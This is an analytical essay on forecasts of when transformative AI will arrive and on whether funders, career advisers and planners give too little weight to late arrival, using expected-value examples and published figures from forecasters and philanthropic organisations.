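# Why planning for advanced AI neglects late arrival: fixation on the median date and other causes

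## What a forecast of AI arrival says, and what a single date leaves out

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the pace of technological progress. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, but many people try to estimate the date. Governments, charitable funders and people choosing a career rely on those estimates when they decide what to work on and how soon that work has to produce results.

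Forecasters use "arrival" to mean different events. One will forecast the year in which AI could do 99% of today's fully remote jobs, another the year in which AI matches the best human experts, and the two could easily be years apart. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord defines arrival by AI's effects on the world. For example, AI could take over from humanity if its aims went wrong, or has left half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He admits that this threshold is vague but chooses it because it matters most to planners, who will usually want a plan to produce results before that point and can expect serious disruption to anything that matures afterwards.

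### The terms, and one real forecast

A careful forecast of AI arrival is a set of probabilities. A forecaster could show hers by dividing 100 counters among a row of boxes, one for each year from now on and a last one marked "never", in proportion to how likely she thinks each is. The result is her *arrival distribution*, and the usual summary figures are read from it.

The *mode* is the fullest box, the most likely year. The *median* is the date of the fiftieth counter from the left, and she gives arrival by that date a 50% chance. The *80% interval* is the span covered by the eighty counters that remain after removing the ten earliest and the ten latest. She thinks there is one chance in five that the truth lies outside it. *Late arrival* will mean every box after 2036, ten years from now, plus the "never" box, unless a source uses a different cutoff.

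Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is among the best-known people who expect advanced AI soon. In March 2026 Ord reported Kokotajlo's probability distribution for the arrival of AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave a 73% chance that 2028 would end without such a system. His median was 2030, his 10th percentile was 2027, and his 90th percentile was somewhere after 2050.

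Ord also divided the same distribution by US presidential term, which makes the probability of late arrival easier to see. The running total adds each term's probability to those of the terms before it.

| Period | Chance of arrival in it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later, if at all | 24% | 100% |

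The bottom row is late arrival almost exactly: about one chance in four, from a leading figure in the early camp.

Kokotajlo's forecast has a *right skew*, meaning that most of the probability is concentrated in the earlier years and the rest forms a long, thin tail of later ones. Its 50th percentile is three years after its 10th, but more than twenty years before its 90th. Forecasts of AI arrival tend to have this shape because the arrival can't be earlier than today but could be any number of years away.

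Skew pulls the summary figures apart. The mode sits at the peak and takes no account of the tail. The median depends on how many counters lie in the tail but not on how far out they lie: push Kokotajlo's last 24 counters, the ones after January 2037, a century further out and his median stays in 2030. The *mean*, the ordinary average of all the dates, does depend on distance. A rough sum shows how much. Put each term's chance at the middle of the term, and suppose that the last 24% arrives on average in 2050. The mean comes out at about 2035. Suppose 2080 instead and it comes out at about 2042. Put a single counter in the "never" box and there is no average date at all. (The 2050 and 2080 are made up for the illustration; the percentages are Kokotajlo's.)

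One person's beliefs can be honestly summarized as "2028", "2030" or a considerably later date, depending on the summary used. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) titled their scenario *AI 2027* after a mode, the single most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. None of these single dates shows how widely the forecast is spread. Ord points out that nearly everyone who is told "four years" will hear something like three to five, when Kokotajlo meant a 10% chance within one year and a 10% chance of more than 25.

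### What has moved since March 2026

Kokotajlo's numbers have since changed. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario, revises its forecasts every few months, and in 2026 it has moved them earlier.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's medians for an "automated coder" earlier. This is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AI at the level of top experts moved about a year and a half earlier. A reader interpreted the group's charts as giving a 50% chance by July 2029, and the reply was just "yes".

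In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts slightly and said they felt somewhat more confident in them because three different methods gave similar dates. The group's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead found this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. The lower figures still leave a 20% chance that the automated coder, an easier milestone than top-expert AI, will not have arrived by the start of 2035.

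The same AI Futures Project update makes the group's forecasts conditional from August on. The dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. This is a reasonable thing to forecast, but planners need to know when AI will in fact arrive. Reading the conditional forecast as an unconditional one leaves out all the late arrival that would come from regulation, treaties or voluntary pauses.

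Then, in November, the forecasts moved sharply earlier. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" (roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human research team without AI) will probably arrive in 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance of top-expert AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. In March, Kokotajlo had put that chance somewhere between 10% and 27%.

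This is a big change, and it makes later dates considerably less likely. But even with a 35% to 65% chance of arrival before 2028, there is a 35% to 65% chance that advanced AI does not arrive by then. Lifland and colleagues also still assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although their post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If those happen, their dates no longer hold.

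### How far apart the forecasters are

Ord's distribution is lopsided in the same way as Kokotajlo's but much broader. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, or about 2029 to 2126. Slightly more than half of his probability therefore falls on late arrival, though he still gives about a one-in-five chance of arrival in the next five years. Some of the gap between the two forecasts comes from their different milestones. Kokotajlo is forecasting AI that matches top experts, while Ord is forecasting AI that is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. That difference seems unlikely to explain a gap of eight years at the median and half a century or more at the far end.

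Other forecasters widen the range at both ends. Ord cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, and the next month that it would almost certainly come by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel falls between them, giving 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a human in any white-collar role.

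A list of medians makes these forecasters look further apart than they are. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians differed widely, but Ord notes that their distributions overlapped a great deal because each had a long tail. He thinks the average of the three would be a reasonable forecast. He also argues more generally for broad distributions. Well-informed people disagree about the date, and anyone with a narrow distribution must assume that those on the other side are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly, when among equals that should happen about half the time. This argument holds only to the extent that the disputants are equals. Someone with good grounds for trusting one camp over the other may narrow the distribution, but the two camps disagree about what counts as good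 grounds.

The November forecast did not end the disagreement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, thought the move towards earlier dates was broadly right, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's report on the automation of AI research is no evidence either way about the further step from AI that excels at AI research to AI that excels at nearly everything. Many people who expect late arrival would grant quite fast progress in automating AI research and still hold that the further step has to wait for things like data from other fields, which take time to collect. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, relies on figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete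 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from benchmarks had implied.

### How "long" came to mean 10 to 20 years

Someone who says "I have long timelines" in 2026 may well expect transformative AI before a child born this year leaves school. Ten years ago, that use of the phrase would have sounded odd. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, traced the change in a 2025 essay. Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" argued that extremely advanced AI might come within our lifetimes, perhaps within 10 or 20 years, and that preparation should start because it could take decades. People with "long timelines" answered that nothing suggested it would come in, say, the next 30 years, so preparing would be wasted effort. Early arrival was the view that needed defending then, and Toner cites an 8,500-word post from 2016 arguing that advanced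 AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

In Ord's summary of her essay, "short" now means something like Amodei's five years, and many firm believers in long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to count as a short timeline.

The label "long timelines" will therefore mislead anyone trying to find out whether planners neglect late arrival. An organisation that has considered nothing later than 2038 can say in good faith that it has considered long timelines. Yet Ord's interval extends to the 2120s, and ordinary forecasts still give some probability to arrival in 30 years or more, which "long" used to mean but now hardly ever does. This is the reason for using a fixed line at 2036, which doesn't move when usage shifts. The shift may also be local. One commenter on Toner's essay objected that long timelines had shortened mainly in tech circles, and described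 a room of computational physicists who laughed and said "not in our lifetimes" when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them.

### The claim

The claim to be tested is that planners give late dates less weight in their plans than in the forecasts they accept. For example, a funder who accepts Kokotajlo's distribution as it stood in March 2026 believes there is about a 24% chance that AI will arrive after January 2037 or never. If nothing she funds would be useful in that case, her plan is inconsistent with her forecast, and we can see this without knowing when AI will arrive.

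Whether planners neglect late arrival depends on whether their plans match their forecasts, not on whether those forecasts are accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everybody had underestimated it, superforecasters (people with strong records at predicting world events) most of all. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. If Todd is right and forecasters should therefore expect earlier arrival, planners should too. A funder who then puts 5% on late arrival and plans accordingly has neglected nothing. The claim that planners neglect late arrival concerns a funder who still puts 24% on it but gives it almost no weight in her plan, and its truth doesn't depend on whether Todd or the sceptics are right.

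A plan that doesn't match the forecast isn't necessarily mistaken. Effort may do more good if AI comes early, when the world is least prepared, and Ord wants governments and academics to put more into early arrival than its probability alone would warrant. His worry that late arrival is neglected concerns a much smaller group, the people who already work on making the arrival of AI go well. He suspects that some of them are betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it, but he isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything they are working on.

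## What is lost by planning around the median date

How much good a plan does depends on when AI arrives. To value a plan without knowing the date, a planner can estimate how much good it would do for each possible date, multiply each estimate by the chance of that date, and add up the results:

$$\text{expected value} = \sum_t p(t)\,v(t)$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that transformative AI arrives in year $t$, with one extra term for "never", and $v(t)$ is the good the plan does in that case. The value $v(t)$ has to include everything that varies with the date, such as whether effort does more good if AI arrives early than if it arrives late, and whether AI would have solved the problem soon afterwards anyway. A funder who can afford only one of two plans should choose the one with the higher total of $p(t)v(t)$ across all years and the "never" case. If she plans around the median, she considers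 $v$ for only one date.

### When one date is enough

Planning around the median date is sometimes harmless. If one of two plans does more good whenever AI arrives, planners will choose it whichever date they assume. It is also harmless when the forecast is so narrow that neither plan's value changes much across it, but forecasts of AI arrival are much wider than that.

A single date also works when a plan's value rises in a straight line with the time until arrival, but it has to be the mean date. For example, if a programme does the same amount of good every year until AI arrives, its expected value is one year's good times the mean number of years until arrival. On Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast, the median was about four years away, and the mean was about nine years away if late arrival comes in 2050 on average. A funder who used the median would undervalue the programme by more than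 half.

There is one kind of choice for which the median is exactly right. Suppose that a slow project does better than a quick one by an amount $G$ if AI arrives after year $T$, and worse by an amount $L$ if AI arrives sooner. Write $F(T)$ for the chance of arrival by year $T$. The slow project is the better choice when

$$(1-F(T))\,G > F(T)\,L, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad F(T) < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

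If $G$ and $L$ are equal, the right-hand side is 50%, and the funder only has to check whether the median falls after $T$. If $G$ is four times $L$, the right-hand side is 80%, and she should check the 80th percentile instead. In Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast, the 80th percentile was after January 2037, at least six years later than his median.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the best single-number forecast also depends on the penalty for errors. The median is best if the penalty is proportional to the size of the error, and the mean if it is proportional to the square of the error. The mode is best, roughly, if only a near-exact forecast counts. If the penalty is larger for each year the forecast is too early than for each year it is too late, the best forecast is some percentile above the 50th.

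Gneiting simulated a volatile asset price and compared two forecasters. One knew the process generating the prices and gave the true mean every day, while the other always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the second had a slightly smaller average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) but a 50% larger squared error. The prices were so skewed that their median was less than half their mean, which made the mean a poor forecast when judged by absolute error.

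But a funder has to use her forecast to choose a project, and the loss from choosing the wrong one needn't grow smoothly with the error in her date. In *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, Ord gives the example of building a European alternative to American AI. He sees no point in trying if transformative AI is two years away, but thinks it could be the most important thing to do if transformative AI is ten years away. A funder whose median is four years away learns very little about that project by asking what it would achieve in four years.

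### Projects that finish after the median

Many projects, such as a doctorate, a new research field or an international treaty, do most of their good only once they are complete. In the simplest model, a project that finishes in year $N$ does all its good if AI arrives after that year and none if AI arrives first. Its expected value is then its full value multiplied by $1-F(N)$, the chance that AI has not arrived by year $N$.

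Someone who plans around the median uses a different multiplier without noticing. She counts the whole value of anything that finishes before the median, and writes off anything that finishes after it. Here are the two multipliers side by side, using Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast:

| Project finishes in | Share of its value kept | Share a median planner assumes |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 72% | 100% |
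| January 2033 | 37% | 0% |
| January 2037 | 24% | 0% |

She dismisses the other two projects and overrates the first. She also reacts far too strongly to small revisions of the median. When Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, anyone planning around it had to cut the value of a project due in early 2029 from full to zero, although the chance that the project would finish too late had only risen from somewhat under half to somewhat over half.

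In the Forethought essay, Ord gives an example from his own work. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, he used to think there wasn't time for another. A book needs about five years to have real impact, because he has to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for it to come out, and then it takes a year or more for enough people to read it and act on it. But he gives transformative AI only about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so the project keeps 80% of the value it would have had if AI were no concern. He now thinks he gave the lack of time too much weight.

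The 80% comes from Ord's forecast. Under Kokotajlo's, the chance of arrival within five years of March 2026 was between 50% and 63%, so the same book would keep between 37% and 50% of its value. Many books wouldn't be worth writing after such a heavy discount, but the remaining value is still well above zero.

Whether a discount matters depends on the alternative. To do at least as much good as work that has its effect at once, a project that keeps a share $1-F(N)$ of its value has to offer at least $1/(1-F(N))$ times as much good before the discount. That is 1.25 times for Ord's book, 2 times for a project that keeps half its value, and, on Kokotajlo's forecast, a little over 4 times for one that finishes in January 2037. Ord told 80,000 Hours that it isn't unusual for a longer project or career to offer ten times the impact of short-run options, and a 20% "haircut" reduces that only to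 eight times.

Ord's examples are AI governance, which was hardly a field ten years ago, and Giving What We Can, the pledge organisation he co-founded in 2009, which more than 10,000 people have since joined. He picked both in hindsight, after they had succeeded. Someone about to found an organisation has to include the many that never grow in her estimate, and her multiplier will usually be much smaller than Ord's was. Ord doesn't claim that long projects are usually better. He guesses that about half of the plans that pay off in the 2030s, and that would be best if AI timelines weren't a concern, should be replaced by something quicker.

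The all-or-nothing model is crude. A half-built organisation may be of some use when AI arrives, and a finished book can keep gaining readers, so its value is greater the later AI comes. Work can also become outdated. Ord expects that by 2035 there could be different leading companies, different core technologies and a US government of unknown character, so a project designed around the present ones might finish on time and be useless. These effects all change $v(t)$, but none of them makes it drop suddenly to zero at the median.

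### Two projects and four presidential terms

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects, and compares them by adding up their expected payoffs across Ord's division of Kokotajlo's March forecast by US presidential term. The quick project is tailored to today's companies and politicians and loses value as they change. The slow project trains people and builds an institution, so it does nothing at first and a lot later. The payoffs are invented, in arbitrary units of good done.

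| AI arrives | Chance | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2029 | 28% | 10 | 0 |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 8 | 2 |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 4 | 15 |
| Later, if at all | 24% | 2 | 30 |
| **Expected value** | | **6.60** | **9.85** |

The median falls in the second term, which is also the most likely one. A funder who looks only at that row sees the quick project win by 8 to 2 and funds it. Multiplying each payoff by its chance and adding gives

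- quick: 0.28 × 10 + 0.35 × 8 + 0.13 × 4 + 0.24 × 2 = 6.60
- slow: 0.28 × 0 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.13 × 15 + 0.24 × 30 = 9.85

so the slow project is better by about half, and by using the median the funder has given up a third of the good she could have expected to do.

The slow project will still probably turn out to have been the wrong pick, because it does better only if AI arrives after January 2033, which has a 37% chance. The other 63% of the time, she will wish she had funded the quick one. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) reports Ord's reply to people who dread this, which is that someone whose years of work are suddenly obsolete may feel like a "chump" without having made the wrong decision in expectation. A planner who tries to minimise the chance of regret will lean towards the median date, because she will choose the project that will probably look better, even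 if the other does more good on average.

This result depends quite a lot on the made-up payoffs. The slow project gets 7.2 of its 9.85 points from the last row, and it would break even with the quick project if its payoff there were about 16.5 instead of 30. If that payoff were 15, as if the institution stopped growing after 2037, the slow project's expected value would fall to 6.25, below the quick project's 6.60. Planning around the median date would then pick the right project, but it would make the quick project look four times as good when the two are nearly tied.

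The result also depends on the probabilities. If the payoffs stay as they were and the 24% in the last row is reduced, with the difference shared proportionally among the other three rows, the slow project stays ahead until the last row falls to about 14%. Kokotajlo's own forecast may have moved close to that threshold within months. In the July interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord gave Kokotajlo's latest figures, apparently from memory, as a 10% chance within nine months, a median of about four years and a 90% chance within 14 years. If those are for the same milestone as in March, the median was still about four years away, but the 90th percentile had moved from after 2050 to 2040. That leaves somewhat more than 10% for arrival after January 2037, which makes the choice between the two projects close, though a funder who followed only the median would have seen almost no change.

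Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, raised a problem that particularly affects the last row. Forecasters who expect early arrival have worked hardest on the early scenarios, and he worried that their late tail might be little more than an admission that AI could take much longer. He also wondered which scenarios the tail included, since AI might be late because the technology is hard or because a war between the US and China has destroyed civilisation. Ord doubted that the forecasters had the second possibility much in mind. The cause of the delay still matters to a planner, because how much good a project does depends on why AI is late as well as how late it is. If half of the 24% were worlds in which both projects are worthless, the quick project would come out ahead, by 6.36 to 6.25.

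Someone who plans around the median neglects early dates as well as late ones. A third project could be an emergency plan that does 40 units of good if AI arrives by January 2029 and none if it arrives later. Its expected value is 0.28 × 40 = 11.2, the highest of the three, but the funder who looks only at the second term values it at nothing. The danger is greater for planners with a later median. Someone who accepts Ord's forecast and plans for 2038 sees no value in anything that would help in the next five years, even though that forecast gives a 1 in 5 chance of needing it.

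In Wiblin's account, Ord uses the example of a town near a volcano to explain what a planner should do instead. Some experts think the volcano could erupt within a year, while others say ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks to divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if the town only plans an evacuation and the eruption comes in ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks. A compromise of preparing for an eruption in year five would leave the town without an evacuation plan for the first year.

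A town or a large funder can prepare for both early and late arrival, but one person choosing a career often can't. Ord argues that people should specialise, so that somebody covers each plausible period but no individual has to cover them all. A person well placed to achieve something now should carry on, and a person with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't drop it because AI might come first. On this view, a person can bet on a single period as long as they know it is a bet and others aren't all making the same one.

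### The median moves away as time passes

The median date moves over time, which is a problem for anyone who accepts all this but still plans to put off long projects and start them if AI turns out to be late.

When a year passes without transformative AI, the forecaster has to remove the probability she gave to that year and scale up the rest so that it totals 100%. Her median then moves later, to the date at which her original cumulative probability is halfway between its current level and 100%.

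In March 2026, Kokotajlo forecast a 28% chance that top-expert AI would arrive by January 2029. If it hasn't arrived by then, and nothing else has changed his mind, his new median will be the date by which he originally gave a 64% chance of arrival, just after January 2033. His median was about four years away in March 2026 and would still be about four years away nearly three years later. If it hasn't arrived by January 2033 either, the median will move to the date by which he originally gave an 81.5% chance, somewhere beyond January 2037.

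Suppose someone has a five-year project and won't start it until the median arrival date is more than five years away. She waits in March 2026, and waits again in January 2029, when the median is about four years away. By January 2033 the median has probably moved far enough out for her to start, and she finishes in January 2038. As of March 2026, the chance that AI would still not have arrived by January 2038 was below 24%. If she had started right away, she would have finished in March 2031, and the chance that AI would not have arrived by then was between 37% and 50%.

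With some forecasts, she would never start. Suppose that AI has a 16% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. The median date is then always about four years away. A five-year project always has a 42% chance of finishing in time, but she rejects it every year because it would end after the median date.

Forecasts change with new evidence, not just the passage of time. In 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its medians earlier even as time passed. Waiting can also be reasonable if the delay is short and an answer is on its way. Ord thinks waiting for certainty is hopeless here because the uncertainty is unlikely to be resolved until the events are upon us. That may be too strong, given how far one year's evidence moved some forecasts. But anyone who waits for an answer should be able to say what evidence they expect and when, rather than only that the median is four years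 away.

Ord nearly made this mistake with *The Precipice*. He wasn't sure he should write it, because he thought advanced AI might be too close, but there was time for the book to come out and draw people into work on the largest risks. This story is weaker evidence than it sounds, because transformative AI hasn't arrived yet. Anyone who gave up a long project for fear that AI would come first, and who would have finished by now, would also have finished in time.

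## How funders, career advisers and policy planners treat late arrival

No large funder seems to publish a breakdown of its grants by the arrival date each depends on, and career advisers don't publish one for their advice. Such a breakdown would be the best evidence of whether planners neglect late arrival. A researcher could estimate how much good each grant would do if advanced AI arrived in 2028, 2033, 2045 or never, add up the estimates for each case, and compare the totals with how likely the funder thinks each case is. A grant that is useful whenever AI arrives would count towards every date.

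A list of rejected proposals would be nearly as good. A funder who keeps rejecting strong projects because they would take eight years gives late dates very little weight, whatever forecast she states. But funders rarely publish these lists. They mostly publish planning dates, reasons and spending totals, which are weaker evidence because an organisation can announce that it may have only three years left and still fund work that will take ten years to produce results.

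### Career advice

80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* is a guide for people who want their careers to do good. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The guide describes the best models as of the end of 2024, so parts of it are out of date. 80,000 Hours considers the chance of an AI-driven technological explosion before 2030 "high enough to act on". It advises people with some work experience to spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. People just starting out may first need one to three years to build skills.

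80,000 Hours' advice extends beyond its headline date of 2030. Even if AGI arrives in three to five years, it expects unusually good opportunities to continue for one to ten years afterwards, so it wants readers to think about their impact over the whole 4 to 15 years. It also tells them to prepare for the possibilities that AGI doesn't happen and that valuable opportunities still exist after 2040, and it recommends that everyone have a backup plan.

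In the same guide, 80,000 Hours expects growth in computing power and in the research workforce to hit bottlenecks around 2028 to 2032, so that, roughly, either AGI comes within five years or progress slows a lot. Anyone who accepts this has to give late arrival some real probability. For that case, the guide mostly offers ways for readers to protect their careers, such as learning skills that keep them employable, and reassurance that five years spent on AI probably won't stop them returning to their old career. It doesn't suggest projects that are worth starting mainly because AI might be late.

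Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, published a book of career advice in 2026 and explained how he thinks about timing in a May interview with 80,000 Hours. He uses three scenarios:

- People at the leading AI companies are right. AI automates AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows in about 2028 to 2030.
- They are somewhat too optimistic. Bottlenecks and slower growth in computing power push the automated AI researcher into the early 2030s.
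- Current methods run out fairly soon and more computing power becomes too expensive. Progress then stalls, potentially for several decades.

Todd thinks established people can concentrate on the first scenario, in which the world is least prepared and they have little time or need to become more influential. A new student can't do much by 2029, but after ten years of rising in government she might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much. So he advises younger people to aim for the second scenario, even though they may be too late. He doesn't think most people should act as if nothing beyond three years matters.

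But Todd doesn't advise anyone to aim for the long plateau, the only one of his scenarios that clearly falls after 2036. In the interview he gives it no probability, and leaves readers to decide how likely each scenario is. Following his advice may do little harm to a reader who gives the plateau a 5% chance but a lot to one who gives it 40%. In Todd's defence, someone who has become influential by 2033 will probably still be influential if AI comes in 2045, and a plateau would give her time to make new plans.

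Todd describes the best year to aim for as the point where two curves cross, one for a person's rising ability to help and the other for the falling value of help. This is a useful picture but not quite the right calculation. If a person's impact in year $t$ is her ability $A(t)$ multiplied by the value of help $L(t)$, the product peaks where

$$\frac{A'(t)}{A(t)} = -\frac{L'(t)}{L(t)}$$

which is when her ability is growing by the same percentage each year as the value of help is falling. Suppose her influence grows by 30% a year at first and by only 10% a year later on, while the value of help falls by 15% a year. She should aim for the year when her growth slows to 15%, wherever the curves happen to cross. (To allow for her forecast as well, $L(t)$ has to include the probability of each date.) Since most people's influence grows fastest when they are young, the correct calculation supports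 Todd's advice that younger people should aim later.

In a July interview for SuperDataScience, Jon Krohn noted that Todd's book treats both preparing for too long and acting too early as mistakes.

Some career advice is based on advanced AI arriving soon. One adviser on policy careers, writing in August 2026, expected recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI can do all the research needed to build better AI, in around four years, with about a 10% chance that it would be possible within one. The adviser concluded that a few moments in the next one to four years may account for most of a person's lifetime impact. On this view, a six-year PhD makes sense in an ordinary career but not in one planned around superintelligence.

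Much of the rest of that advice would suit someone who was very unsure of the date. The adviser recommends staying flexible, trying many small projects and making new plans every few months. The adviser is also wary of naming arrival dates, because the years beforehand won't be calm. The advice on PhDs fits less well with uncertainty, because it assumes that the next four years are almost all that matters.

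### When slow training is worth it

A simple calculation shows how much the case for a PhD depends on when advanced AI arrives. Suppose someone has $N$ years in which she could be useful and spends $s$ of them training, with no impact during that time. To have as much total impact as she would without training, she must multiply her yearly impact by $N/(N-s)$. The table gives this multiple for one year of training and for a six-year PhD.

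| Useful years available | One year of training | Six-year PhD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | Can't pay off |
| 10 | 1.11 | 2.50 |
| 15 | 1.07 | 1.67 |
| 30 | 1.03 | 1.25 |

80,000 Hours suggests that a year spent becoming 30% more productive or influential is probably a good deal. By this calculation it is, as long as she has more than about four years and four months available, which is true for nearly all of the 4-to-15-year range that the guide considers. The longest courses of study it mentions, finishing college and a master's degree in machine learning, also meet this test fairly easily.

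The value of the PhD depends much more on the tail of the forecast. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that she has 4 useful years and a 50% chance that she has 30. Without the PhD she expects 17 useful years, and with it she expects 12, all from the 30-year case. The PhD is worth doing if it makes her at least 1.42 times as effective. If she had considered only the four-year case, she would have rejected the PhD however much it helped.

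All of this assumes that every year counts equally, which people who advise haste would dispute. If each of the four years in the early case is worth five ordinary ones, the PhD has to make her 2.08 times as effective to be worthwhile. That is a much larger gain, but some people would still achieve it, particularly in fields that rarely hire anyone without a doctorate. Others could learn the same things on the job in a year, and for them the PhD isn't worthwhile on either assumption. General advice for or against PhDs is likely to be wrong for many people who hear it.

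### Funders

Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has published more about its assumptions than most funders. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million to AI safety, security and related field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The total for 2026 is on track to pass $1 billion. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

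Coefficient Giving's total giving grew by over 50% in 2025, while its AI giving more than doubled, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. These figures show that AI has become a bigger priority for the funder. But a funder with no view about when advanced AI will arrive might spend the same way if it became convinced that AI mattered more.

The head of Coefficient Giving's AI work has moved towards expecting transformative AI sooner, potentially within the next few years, and gives this as one reason for the urgency. The other main reason, which is unrelated to the arrival date, is that Coefficient Giving expects a lot of new philanthropic money and wants organisations to be ready to use it. The head of the AI work is uncertain about the date and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if transformative AI takes a long time to arrive.

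Coefficient Giving also has a team, launched in 2025 and led by Claire Zabel, that plans for what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Its other AI teams cover particular subjects and hedge across possible arrival dates. It describes no equivalent team for late arrival. This imbalance would matter much more if the early-arrival team controlled most of the money than if it were a small group advising the others, but Coefficient Giving doesn't say how it divides the budget among its teams.

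Some of the new grants it describes don't fit well with the idea that urgency crowds out slow work. They include $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), and an initial $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Founding an organisation and building a field are two of Ord's own examples of work that takes years to pay off. Coefficient Giving approved the mathematicians' institute 12 days after its first conversation about it, but the project itself is still a long-term one. The funder argues that money is worth more now than in two years because organisations need time to hire and grow.

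In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff explain that as their timelines shortened, they put more effort into finding people to fill particular gaps, and closed an open call for proposals to free up the time. Closing the call could shut out slow projects that nobody at the funder had thought of, but it could equally shut out quick ones. The staff say they closed it because they had too few grantmakers, and they would rather have kept both the open call and the targeted search.

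The same caution applies to changes at EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources). It is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and launched a Transformative AI Fund in August 2026. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* page lists training researchers and building up the field as part of the new fund's remit. That work should also be useful if AI is late, even though the new name sounds like a move away from the long term.

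Funders outside AI safety show little sign of neglecting late arrival. GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective global health programmes, expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in grants in 2026. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) attributes this growth to a larger and more experienced research team, bigger grants, cuts in foreign aid and a lower threshold for funding. It doesn't list AI among the reasons or give a date for AI's arrival.

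GiveWell's discount rate from about 2022 suggests that it then assumed quite a late date for transformative AI, perhaps without meaning to. It reduced the value of future benefits by 4% a year, and 1.4 percentage points of that covered the risk that some major change would upset its estimates. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* compares this with forecasts of the time. Ajeya Cotra's 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040 implies about 3.8% a year if the yearly chance is constant. By the same method, even if all of GiveWell's 1.4% had been for AI, the chance of arrival would not have reached 50% until about 2071.

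Raising GiveWell's discount rate from 4% to 7% would have cut the estimated value of its deworming charities by 45% to 46%. A reader of that post replied that AI might take years after its arrival to affect the poorest countries, which would justify a smaller increase. These numbers are old and may not reflect what GiveWell does now, but at the time its model was easier to criticize for neglecting early arrival than for neglecting late arrival.

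AI forecasts have since begun to influence global health spending, though people disagree about how much. In July 2026, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving was raising its commitment from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expects more money for this kind of work in future. Shorter AI timelines are a secondary reason, since AI might make the world rich enough to need less aid, and two of the people responsible disagree about the timelines. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, by a commentator who runs a global health fund and declares a conflict of interest, concludes that expected AI wealth and short timelines now determine the budgets for bednets and vaccinations, but Coefficient Giving's own account doesn't support giving timelines that much weight.

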